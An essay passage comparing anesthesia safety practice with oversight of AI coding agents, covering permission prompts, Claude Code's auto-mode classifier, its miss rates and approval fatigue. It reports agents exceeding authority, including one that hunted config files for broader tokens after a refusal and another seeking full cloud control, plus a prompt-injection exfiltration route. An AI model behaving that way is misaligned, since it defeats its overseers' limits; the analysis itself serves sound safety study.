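| Block the error | Connectors that fit only one gas | Credentials limited to the task; actions that nobody can approve |
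| Check the actual state | Measure inhaled oxygen and override unsafe settings | Check what a destructive command will affect before running it |
| Limit the damage | Backup oxygen cylinder | Snapshots, delayed deletion and separate backups |
| Warn | Low-pressure alarm | Permission prompt |
| Train and check | Machine checkout and simulator practice | Test the backups and rehearse restoring them |

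Haller puts protective equipment last because a helmet does little in a major crash. Limiting damage should rank higher for agents, since a good backup can restore every deleted record, though it can't make a leaked password secret again.

An isolated environment, or sandbox, offers the most protection, but it takes work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs its own configuration, and that anything requiring access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Developers will therefore be tempted to allow the sandbox more access than a task needs.

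A credential, such as a password or access token, determines what a program can reach. A narrow credential resembles a gas-specific connector because it blocks every use outside its scope, including uses nobody thought to prohibit. This protection fails if the agent can also reach a broader credential. In one incident from Anthropic's log, an agent was refused access and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports another incident, in which someone asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account, but the automated check blocked the attempt.

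Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve certain categories of action, even at the user's request. These "hard denies" include sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The user can still run the command personally or leave auto mode. Unlike a connector, a hard deny depends on the classifier recognizing the action. A deny rule that the harness enforces is more predictable, but it may miss the same action in a different form.

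The classifier makes mistakes even with clear instructions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. That result doesn't show how much the miss rate on real cases has improved.

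State checks address a different problem. The same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on the circumstances. For example, "git reset --hard" discards changes that a programmer has not yet saved to the project's history. It does no harm if there are no such changes, but otherwise it can erase a day's work. Before such a command runs, the classifier's input now includes whether there are unsaved changes. This is more like measuring the oxygen a patient inhales than measuring the pressure in the pipe.

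### How users remove the limits

Many users weaken these protections themselves. Claude Code's users can write allow-rules, which let matching commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for Bash, the program through which the agent runs text commands. It also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad.

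A rule that allows any command beginning with "python" permits practically anything, because Python can run whatever program the agent writes, including one that deletes files. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% refer to all active users or only to those who had written rules. If they refer to all users, almost everyone who wrote rules had permitted practically anything, and if they refer only to rule-writers, about a quarter of all users had. Either way, the protection was much weaker than the number of prompts might suggest.

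In addition, 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks. These figures predate Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default in August, so the proportions may have changed. Auto mode suspends allow-rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, but they apply again when the user switches modes. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules will inevitably be incomplete.

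The missing index pin in New Haven is an obvious parallel, although the Claude Code users were using settings the product offered. A safeguard that interrupts routine work gives people a reason to remove it. Some anesthetic machines let staff skip the self-test in an emergency, but only a limited number of times before they must complete it. An agent's harness could similarly allow only a few sessions without checks, or allow them only in an isolated environment. A limit on bypasses would work better if the ordinary checks were also less disruptive, because users might otherwise switch to a product without the limit.

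### Deleting database rows, layer by layer

Suppose a supervisor asks an agent to delete 200 test accounts from a customer database. The agent writes a command that deletes every account with "test" in the email address. The command also matches addresses containing "contest" or "latest," so it would delete 3,100 accounts, most of them real customers'. Anthropic rates deleting rows from a live database at 7 on a 10-point scale of harm.

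If the agent is working on an isolated copy, the mistake does no harm. The supervisor can compare the copy with the original, notice the missing customers and correct the command. But someone eventually has to run the corrected command on the live database, and the hazard returns when they do.

On the live database, a narrow credential could restrict the agent to deleting rows marked as test data. The faulty command would then fail or remove only test accounts, depending on how the company set up the restriction. This works only if staff marked those accounts correctly and the agent can't find an administrator's password in a configuration file.

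A ban on all deletions would prevent the mistake but make the task impossible. The company could instead forbid the agent to delete whole tables or backups, which this request doesn't require. This narrower ban would not catch the faulty command, but it would prevent much worse losses.

A state check would catch it. Before running the command, the harness could count the matching rows, find 3,100 instead of the expected 200, and stop. It could also show a sample, in case the command matched the wrong 200 rows. Counting takes little effort, and the supervisor usually has some idea of how many rows should be removed.

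If the command still gets through, the database could hide the rows for 30 days before erasing them, or the company could restore them from a backup the agent can't reach. Such a backup would also have helped Grigorev and PocketOS. Restoring every row would still not recall any automatic emails telling customers that their accounts had closed.

A permission prompt could also help if it showed the number of rows and some of the names. Someone would still have to read it, though, and most of the paid testers in an Anthropic experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. Gaba described the same problem in 2004 with computer prompts to confirm emptying the trash, which frequent users approve out of habit.

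Regular checks would confirm that the backup exists and is complete, and in a timed drill someone would restore the database from it. The company could then discover a problem such as a missing password before an outage. Telling the agent to be careful would probably help least, because it was already trying to delete only the test accounts when it issued the faulty command. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

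### Wrong connections that nobody has listed

An anesthetic machine handles a few gases, and engineers know which hose belongs in which socket. But a general-purpose agent can write new programs, so no one can list all its possible errors in advance. Haller acknowledges a similar limit in medicine, where most strategies in the hierarchy require a clearly identified work process.

This is a serious objection to lists of forbidden commands, but gas connectors don't rely on a list of forbidden gases. An oxygen socket accepts only oxygen fittings. Narrow credentials follow the same principle. If an agent has no access to a company's payroll system, the company doesn't need to predict every way the agent might damage it. But somebody must decide what each task requires, and general-purpose agents are attractive partly because they spare people that work.

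Safeguards can also target results instead of commands, since there are far fewer results worth guarding against than commands that could produce them. A machine that measures inhaled oxygen can respond to a low reading whether the cause is a crossed pipe or a bad setting. Similarly, a limit on how many records an agent can delete applies whether the agent uses a database command or a Python script, provided the database itself enforces the limit.

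Whether some actions are safe still depends on context. Sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one is a leak. Anthropic's classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, which resolves many of these cases. If the destination is trusted but a particular file should not go there, the classifier can catch the problem only if someone has written a rule about that file or it infers what the user would want. A company that gives an agent broad access to live systems relies on that inference much of the time.

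## Monitors, alarms and repeated approval requests

When no safeguard blocks a dangerous action, somebody has to notice it in time. Anesthetists got help with this in the 1980s from instruments that showed changes in the patient they could not otherwise see, but supervisors of AI agents mostly get requests for approval.

A signal, an alarm and a demand for a decision are easy to confuse, because a single box on a screen can be all three. A signal is information about the patient or the agent, such as a continuous reading of blood oxygen. An alarm sounds when a signal crosses a threshold. The anesthetist can decide that nothing is wrong and carry on, and the ventilator keeps running throughout. A demand for a decision, such as a permission prompt, halts the work until someone answers. Permission prompts often give the supervisor very little information, perhaps one line of code. People can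 overlook a signal or switch off an alarm, but anyone who wants the agent to continue has to answer the prompt, and they can do so without thinking about it.

### The monitoring standards of 1985 and 1986

Into the 1980s, some anesthetists left a patient on the ventilator while they took a break or fetched supplies. Others checked the equipment about every five minutes, wrote down the readings and went back to the crossword, as Eichhorn (2020) recalls in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*. Eichhorn chaired the Harvard Medical School committee that set out to change these practices, partly for financial reasons. Anesthesiologists made up 3% of the faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12% of malpractice payouts.

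The Harvard department adopted its rules in March 1985, and Gravenstein (1986) reproduces the monitoring requirements in *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring??*. Anesthetists had to measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes and keep an electrocardiogram on display. They also had to monitor breathing and circulation continuously, but they could choose how, and watching the breathing bag or keeping a finger on the pulse was enough. A disconnection alarm had to be on whenever a ventilator was running, and the circuit needed a low-oxygen alarm. An anesthetist had to be present throughout. The department had expected resistance to mandatory standards but met none, according to *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986).

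The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted its own standards on 21 October 1986. The first was the same rule about presence. Under the text APSF published, an anesthetist called away to an emergency had to weigh it against the patient's condition and choose carefully who would take over. The second standard required continual evaluation of the patient's oxygenation, breathing, circulation and temperature. It made the same two alarms compulsory as Harvard had, but only "encouraged" the two new instruments, the pulse oximeter and the capnograph. Eichhorn reported at the time, in *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards*, that the committee thought it impractical to require expensive equipment while supply and consistency were in doubt. Pulse oximetry became compulsory in 1989 and capnography some years later.

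Both groups deliberately called their rules "standards" instead of "guidelines". Eichhorn believes an anesthetist who willfully departed from them and injured a patient was bound to lose in court. He also thinks the profession may not have heard enough that the rules were meant to change behavior. The instruments were meant to support an anesthetist who paid constant attention.

Gravenstein, writing after the first set of rules and before the second, admitted that readers would "search in vain for scientific evidence" that any of the rules helped the average patient. He expected them to spread anyway, because anyone who ignored them would have to explain what harm they could do. He also repeated a favorite story of people who distrusted the stethoscope as a monitor. In the story, an anesthetist was listening to a patient's heart and breathing through a long tube, and didn't notice the silence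 when someone secretly clamped it. Anthropic tested programmers' attention in much the same way in 2026.

### What oximetry and capnography reveal

A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin, usually at a fingertip, to measure how much oxygen the blood carries. Before oximeters were available, anesthetists judged oxygen levels mainly from the patient's color. The device beeps with every heartbeat, and the pitch drops as the oxygen level drops, so an anesthetist can follow the patient's pulse and oxygen by ear while doing something else.

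A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in exhaled breath. If the breathing circuit disconnects or the patient stops breathing, the trace goes flat within a breath or two. It also shows when someone has put the breathing tube into the esophagus instead of the windpipe. Patients were dying because clinicians discovered this mistake too late, which particularly worried Ellison Pierce, the society's president in 1984. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the standards recommended carbon dioxide analysis as a reliable check on the tube's position.

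The oximeter and the capnograph each detect some problems sooner than the other. When a patient who has breathed pure oxygen stops breathing, several minutes can pass before the oximeter shows much change, but the capnograph shows almost at once that breathing has stopped. If a crossed pipe delivers nitrous oxide instead of oxygen, the patient at first keeps exhaling carbon dioxide normally, so the warning comes from the oximeter.

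### The Danish trial

To test whether oximetry improved patients' outcomes, Danish researchers randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have it or not during the operation and in the recovery room. Staff diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often in the oximetry group and responded, for instance by giving more supplemental oxygen in recovery. Signs that the heart muscle was short of blood appeared during the operation in 12 patients with oximetry and 26 without. But 10% of the oximetry group and 9.4% of the control group had complications after surgery, a difference that chance could explain, and equal numbers died in the hospital.

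The 19-fold figure refers to diagnosed episodes of low oxygen. Staff without an oximeter presumably missed most episodes, so the trial doesn't suggest that oximetry caused any. Cochrane's systematic review of the trials, *Does monitoring oxygen level with a pulse oximeter during and after surgery*, reports that low oxygen was 1.5 to 3 times less common in the recovery room among patients who had oximetry.

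The review covers five trials with 22,992 patients, nine-tenths of them from the Danish study. It found no evidence that oximetry affects the outcome of anesthesia and called its value "questionable". The trials took place in developed countries with good care, and the reviewers thought oximetry might make more difference where care is less comprehensive.

These results are good evidence against a large effect on common complications, but they provide little evidence about the rare disasters that led to the standards. Islam and Auerbach, in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a chapter of a US government evidence review, suspect the benefit is too small for any feasible trial to detect. They cite Eichhorn's count of 11 major accidents caused solely by anesthesia in just over a million cases at the Harvard hospitals from 1976 to 1988. At that rate, each half of the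 Danish trial had roughly a one-in-nine chance of including such an accident.

Only one of the Harvard accidents happened after the standards took effect in mid-1985. If the earlier rate had continued, there would have been about three, so the drop could be luck, and Islam and Auerbach note that it was not statistically significant. Anesthetists adopted the monitors without waiting for better proof. In the Danish trial, 80% of those who answered a questionnaire felt more secure with an oximeter, and 18% remembered a case in which one had helped avert something serious. (Deaths from anesthesia did fall over these decades, but much else changed too.)

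This trial suggests that counting the dangerous commands caught is not enough to judge the oversight of AI agents. Catching a command, like diagnosing low oxygen, is a step toward preventing harm, but how much harm it prevents still needs to be measured.

### Alarms that people switch off

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alarms when they are frequent and most need no action. Islam and Auerbach cite a study of intensive care in which an alarm sounded every 37 minutes and 72% of alarms required no change in the patient's care. That is about 39 alarms a day, of which about 11 required a change. Some of the rest would have been false alarms, caused by a slipped sensor, for example, and others would have been nuisance alarms, which correctly reported something harmless. The 72% includes both, so the false-alarm rate was lower. The figure also comes from intensive care, where staff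 often watch several patients at once. A high rate of alarms that need no action does not by itself show that people have stopped responding.

Malpractice claims show that some anesthetists have silenced their alarms. *APSF Workshop Recommends New Standards* (Olympio, 2004) reports that 26 of 6,448 claims from 1970 to 2002 concerned injuries related to alarms. Someone had turned the alarm off in 54% of the 26, and the monitor was missing or broken in another 31%. Nearly all the patients died or suffered brain damage. Twenty-six claims in three decades is a small number, but nobody counted how often anesthetists silenced an alarm and no injury followed.

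The workshop debated whether the oximeter's tone was itself an alarm. Julian Goldman, an anesthesiologist, compared it to a Geiger counter, whose clicks track the radiation level instead of sounding only at a threshold. Others noted that many clinicians can't hear the change in pitch, and in some of the claims the surgeon had asked for the tone to be off. The workshop still backed the tone unanimously. From October 2005, the society's standards required the tone, the low-oxygen alarm and the capnograph's alarm to be audible, according to APSF's *ASA and AANA Modify Standards to Include Audible Alarms* (2006). This rule keeps alarms on without reducing the number of useless ones, which were presumably one reason people had turned alarms off.

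Anesthetists also use sounds much less insistent than alarms. Sanchez Svensson (2007), in *Monitoring practice and alarm technology in anaesthesiology*, observed anesthetists during ordinary operations. Their machines measured blood pressure every one to three minutes, with a progress bar showing the time left and a single sound when a new reading was ready. One anesthetist glanced at the bar, sat up, heard the sound, looked at the reading and turned away. The sound also gave anesthetists a regular occasion to check everything else on the monitor, but they didn't have to respond, and the anesthetic continued if they were busy. The colored status window in Sidekick gives supervisors of AI agents a similar cue, whereas a permission prompt stops the agent every time.

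### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent asked them to approve. The company treats the high approval rate for prompts as a sign of reflexive clicking, and the plan rejections as evidence that people still scrutinize larger decisions.

Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of its staff's real requests to act outside the sandbox. Boredom can't explain that rate, because the reviewer is software. People may also reject a plan because they want to change part of it, which is more common with a first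 draft than with a routine command. To measure attention, researchers need commands they know to be dangerous.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did nothing. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated action check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

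The automated check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that the check allowed. Given the totals, both must have blocked 137 and missed 110. Adding a tester's judgment to the automated check would have raised the number of commands blocked from 937 to 943.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap, and people who reach 50 prompts may be the ones who click quickly. Even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for the approvals. Testers may already have been in the habit of approving prompts, failed to understand the commands, or seen no reason to care.

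The last possibility is a serious weakness in the study. The testers worked in a test environment and had no projects of their own to protect. They did know they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this might have made them more careful. On balance, the experiment probably underestimates how well a programmer would do when guarding a database that matters to them. But even someone who did three times as well would catch about 41%, less than half the automated check's rate.

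Anthropic was also testing its own product just before making it the default. Using an outside vendor reduces one source of bias, but the result still depends on which commands counted as "clearly dangerous", and clear dangers are easier for a classifier to detect. The classifier caught 83% of the 52 real cases of overstepping that the company had collected earlier.

People performed much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The study had 113 participants from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what participants had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaches. For a second group, a model let eight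 actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreaches. This group blocked 53.9%, no better than the first group, even though it received only a little over half as many prompts.

Yan's participants may have caught so many more bad actions than Anthropic's testers because they read descriptions in plain language and saw a bad action every few minutes. Some of the excesses were also mild, such as calling the airport, which most people were happy for the agent to do. The two catch rates therefore aren't directly comparable, but together the studies suggest that how well people catch a bad action depends heavily on whether they can understand the prompt and how often something is wrong.

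### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share their data. It scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

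This evidence measures harm more directly than the experiment, but the comparison is less reliable. Auto mode was optional at the time, and the people who chose it may have done different work from those who didn't. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag a session when an agent attempts something dangerous, even if the automated check blocks it. Auto mode would then add harmless sessions to its total of flagged sessions, which would lower its percentage without reducing harm. A better study would randomly assign the modes and count harmful actions per thousand sessions, whether flagged or not.

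### Ten dangerous commands among 10,000 prompts

Suppose ten prompts in 10,000 would authorize dangerous commands. At the 89% catch rate from August, an automated check would stop about nine of the ten and let one through. It would also block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless commands, based on the 0.4% false-block rate Anthropic measured on 10,000 actions from its own staff's sessions in March.

| Who or what decides | Dangerous commands stopped, of 10 | Harmless commands blocked, of 9,990 |
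|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, all sessions | 1.4 | Not reported |
| The same testers after 50 or more prompts | About 0.5 | Not reported |
| Automated check (August catch rate, March false-block rate) | 8.9 | 40 |
| The check's fast first stage alone (March) | 9.3 | 849 |
| The check, at its rates on deliberately vague requests | 3.0 | 3,187 |

About four in five of the check's 49 blocks are mistakes, a higher share than for the intensive-care alarms. Even a good classifier can have this ratio, because dangerous commands are so rare in the example that a tiny error rate on harmless ones produces more mistaken blocks than correct ones. These mistakes do less harm than false alarms, because a blocked command normally goes back to the agent, which looks for another way to do the task. In an illustration from Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review and the reviewer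 denied seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

The fourth row shows the usual trade-off in setting an alarm. Claude Code's check starts with a fast filter that errs toward blocking, and a slower stage then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. Using the filter alone would catch slightly more but add about 800 false blocks.

The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode. Ji and colleagues gave the agent 128 software-operations tasks in which the goal was clear but its limits were not. Among the actions that the check reviewed, it missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. The check doesn't review edits to files inside the project, which made up over a third of all the actions that changed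 something, so the overall miss rate was higher, at 81%. The tasks were chosen to be difficult, so these rates don't describe ordinary work, and Anthropic's rates don't describe vague requests. A company can expect rates between the two, depending on how its staff write instructions.

The company could also send the 49 blocked commands to a person. Roughly one in five or six would be dangerous, instead of one in a thousand, and 49 is few enough to read. But Yan's participants approved 46% of the bad actions that the model had correctly referred to them. If programmers approved dangerous commands at the same rate, the number stopped would fall from nine to about five.

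### Fewer prompts, plans and planted tests

Cutting the number of prompts is the obvious remedy for approval fatigue. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated it with artificial approvers whose chance of approving rose with every prompt, and concluded that "fewer prompts help only if the prompts that remain are the ones that matter". The fatigue was an assumption in that model, so it can't show how real people tire, but Yan's results point to a further problem. Participants in a third group wrote their own rules in advance and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, got about 11 prompts instead of 18, and blocked only about 40% of the excesses. (The researcher filled part of this group later, without random assignment.)

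Approval prompts also need to give users more information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compared dangerous commands with harmless ones that had identical wording. Automated approvers that read only the text tended to block both or neither. An approver that saw the command's observed effects reduced both harm and false blocks, blocking only 1.0% of these harmless commands. People would probably benefit from the same information. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts could also show whether an action is recoverable. It warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, since people under pressure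 to deliver may approve just to keep work moving.

Plan review replaces many small questions with one large one. The evidence for it is the 39% rejection rate of plans and the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based supervision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that plans are among the most informative approval requests, while most prompts in real products show only a command. But plans can't include choices the agent hasn't made yet. Nobody has published a planted-danger test of plan review comparable to Anthropic's test of prompts, so we don't know whether people who reject 39% of plans would notice one bad step in a long plan.

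As another remedy, a company could copy Anthropic's experiment by planting harmless test prompts in its own staff's sessions and measuring how many they catch. With one test per 200 prompts, a supervisor would see 50 tests among 10,000 real prompts, enough to distinguish someone who catches most of them from someone who catches hardly any. The tests would also make dangerous-looking prompts less rare. But Anthropic used the method to measure attention, and whether it also improves attention is unknown. The visible failures in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues seemed to keep people alert only briefly. Supervisors may also resent the tests or learn to recognize them, particularly if managers use the scores to punish people. The scores would be more useful for judging the prompts than the staff. If nobody in a department catches a certain kind of planted command, the prompt for it is not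 working.

### Should people stop approving routine actions?

The case for removing routine prompts rests on how badly people answer them and on what users do to avoid them. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's users, much like Claude Code's, grant full access or write very broad rules. A check that people leave on may protect them better than a stricter one they turn off. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who has often warned about the security of coding agents, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approvals.

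Willison points out, however, that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in material the agent reads. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic made 720 such attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and all failed, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files with a second tool, which secretly sends out the user's data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this attack, because neither step looks suspicious. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which applies the hierarchy of controls.

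Independent tests have also produced worse results than the companies' own. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran three products on the tasks Ji's group had devised. Claude Code's check approved 54% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, Alibaba's Qwen Code 80% and Codex 93%. Using a stronger model did not fix this. Claude Code missed fewer of these actions with a stronger model, but only because the model refused to give any detailed verdicts. Claude Code counts such refusals as blocks, so false blocks rose sharply.

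The explanation lies mostly in the requests. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without mentioning that some belonged to a colleague. When the researchers added a sentence stating whose files the agent could delete and where, the products' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The products also blocked fewer legitimate actions.

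This is a good argument for keeping a person involved, but not for keeping the prompts. A user knows which files belong to a colleague, which is information the automated check lacks. A prompt could give that user a chance to object, and a careful user on an important system might take it. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. Its own experiment suggests that such people are rare, but it tested commands that anyone should have refused, and neither Ji's group nor Yang's tested its vague tasks on human reviewers. Comparing an automated check with people working on their own systems, under rules they never wrote down, would settle the dispute, but no such comparison has appeared yet.

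Without prompts, supervisors may also lose track of the work. In one operation that Sanchez Svensson observed, a senior colleague joined partway through, saw the patient's blood pressure climbing and had to ask what was going on. The anesthetist who had been there knew that the surgeon had just cut into the scalp and that the patient had already been given a drug for the pain. A supervisor whom the software calls in after three blocked commands also arrives partway through, and can ask only the agent what happened. Clicking through prompts wouldn't necessarily have kept the supervisor informed, but a signal they could follow without answering might have.

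Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an intermediate design, a prototype at the autonomous-driving company Nuro in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. The evidence so far suggests that a person should review irreversible changes to important systems and automated checks should handle the rest, provided the agent's access is narrow. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their check offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

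A supervisor may help most by stating limits before the agent starts. When Yang and colleagues reran the complete tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed an action outside them in 384 runs. A sentence such as "only my files, only in the development area" takes a few seconds to write. But the researchers took their sentences from the answer key, while a user has no answer key and must think to exclude the colleague's files.

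## Did anesthesia deaths fall, and did these methods cause it?

People who recommend anesthesia's safety methods to other fields usually cite the overall fall in deaths. The best-known account comes from *To Err Is Human*, a report by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body. According to the report, as quoted in *Patient Safety*, an article for anesthesiologists, the specialty cut its mortality from two deaths per 10,000 anesthetics to one per 200,000 to 300,000. The Institute credited new technology, guidelines and standards, human-factors methods such as simulation, the founding of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, and a leader who championed the cause.

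Those figures imply a 40- to 60-fold improvement. *The Perioperative Surgical Home* also credits the Institute but gives one death per 1,000 anesthetics in 1940 and one per 15,000 today, a 15-fold improvement. *Pediatric Anesthesia Specialty Societies and Multi-Institutional Collaborations* reports a fall from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 13,000 over 50 years, about a fivefold improvement. Oddly, the largest improvement covers the shortest period, since the Institute's comparison starts in the 1980s.

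The fall in deaths is a reason to copy the methods only if four things are true:

1. Deaths from anesthesia fell.
2. They fell after the reforms, not before.
3. The reforms caused the fall.
4. Within the reforms, the changes to equipment and displays did much of the work.

The evidence gets thinner at each step.

### One set of deaths, five death rates

Anesthesia-related mortality is the number of deaths to which the anesthetic contributed, divided by the number of anesthetics given. Researchers have never agreed on what "contributed" means, and the definition they choose greatly affects the rate. The best demonstration is *Anesthesia safety* (Lagasse, 2002), which includes data from two university hospital networks in the 1990s.

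The two networks gave 184,472 anesthetics, and 347 patients died during the procedure or within two days. Each department's anesthesiologists met monthly to review the deaths. They decided whether an anesthetist's error had contributed and graded the contribution from minor to major.

| Deaths counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths within two days | 347 | 1 in 532 |
| Anesthetist's error contributed | 14 | 1 in 13,177 |
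| Anesthetist's error made a major contribution | 4 | 1 in 46,118 |
| Anesthetist's error contributed and legal action followed | 3 | 1 in 61,490 |
| The same, among fairly healthy patients only | 1 | 1 in 126,711 |

Every row covers the same hospitals and the same care, so someone who quoted the second row for one decade and the last row for the next would report a nearly tenfold improvement that never happened.

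The lower rows are also based on very few deaths. With only four deaths, random variation alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 170,000.

The definition also means we can't use the 14 deaths to work out how many deaths a better machine would have prevented. The committees classed equipment failure despite proper use as a "system error", so a death caused by a sticking valve would not be among the 14. They classed misuse of equipment as human error, even if the design made misuse more likely.

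### Deaths since the 1940s

In *Study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery*, Beecher and Todd (1954) reviewed 7,977 deaths among 599,548 surgical patients at ten university hospitals from 1948 to 1952. They found that anesthesia was the primary cause or an important contributing cause of one death per 1,560 patients, or 64 per 100,000, and calculated that in 1952 it killed 2.4 times as many people as polio. Anesthesia was the primary cause of 224 deaths, or 37 per 100,000.

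*The Baltimore Anesthesia Study Committee* (Phillips, Frazier and colleagues, 1960) reported 40 anesthesia-related deaths per 100,000 operations for 1953 to 1959. The committee judged anesthesia the principal cause of 6.3% of 1,024 postoperative deaths and a contributing factor in another 12.9%. If the rate covers both groups, anesthesia was the principal cause of about 13 deaths per 100,000 operations.

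*Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012) pooled 87 studies covering more than 21.4 million general anesthetics. Deaths due solely to anesthesia fell from 357 per million before the 1970s to 52 per million in the 1970s and 1980s, then to 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s. The table below shows the paper's figures for more developed countries, with two wider counts for comparison.

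| Deaths per million anesthetics | Before the 1970s | 1970s–80s | 1990s–2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due solely to anesthesia | 357 | 32 | 25 |
| Due partly to anesthesia | 684 | 234 | 85 |
| From any cause around the time of surgery | 10,467 | 1,982 | 1,095 |

All three rates fell by roughly 90%. The exact numbers are unreliable because the pooled studies come from different hospitals with different definitions, but it is hard to imagine an error large enough to create that fall. Patients also became sicker over the period, which should have pushed the rates up. There is strong evidence that anesthesia became much safer between the 1950s and the 2000s, at least in richer countries. In less developed countries, deaths due partly to anesthesia became slightly more common.

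Beecher and Todd's rate of 64 deaths per 100,000 is 640 per million, close to the early figure for deaths due partly to anesthesia. Comparing it with the later 34 per million gives a 19-fold improvement, but the two figures use different definitions. Old figures can also be mistaken for current ones. *Litigation in Anesthesia and Intensive Care Units*, a much later Italian study, gives 64 per 100,000 in the present tense as the rate of deaths "directly attributable to anesthesia".

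Researchers led by Guohua Li searched US death certificates from 1999 to 2005 for codes that mention anesthesia and estimated a far lower rate, 8.2 deaths per million surgical discharges. Lagasse's 1 in 13,177, from the same country only a few years earlier, is 76 per million, about nine times as high. American anesthetists can't have become nine times safer in that time. Li's team counted a death only if someone wrote an anesthetic complication on the certificate, whereas Lagasse's committees looked for errors. The denominators also differ, since one hospital stay can include several anesthetics.

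Li, Warner and Sun accept in *In Reply* (2009) that their codes miss some deaths, but argue that adding broader codes, such as hemorrhage during surgery, would bring in many deaths that had little to do with anesthesia. They also distrust expert panels, because even experts may disagree about anesthesia's role in a death. They advise following the trend with the same indicators and data system despite any flaws, which works as long as the flaws stay constant.

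### How much of the fall came before the reforms?

Most of these reforms date from 1978 onward. Cooper's group published its first incident study that year, and Harvard's monitoring standards followed in 1985 and the national standards in 1986. In the more developed countries, deaths due solely to anesthesia fell by 332 per million over the whole period, and 325 per million of that decline had already occurred by the 1970s and 1980s. Bainbridge and colleagues conclude that the improvement began before the specialty's organized safety efforts.

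The pooled data don't show more precisely when deaths fell. The middle period runs to 1989, so it includes several years of the new standards. Some improvements to machines also came before the organized movement and could have contributed to the early fall. For example, Calverley's hospital was fitting spokes to its oxygen knobs in 1971.

The timing also looks different for deaths due partly to anesthesia. These fell almost threefold between the first and second periods and almost threefold again between the second and third, so on this wider definition a large proportional improvement did follow the reforms. The wider definition may also be the better one here, because a monitor that gives an anesthetist more warning should help sick patients, whose deaths usually have several causes.

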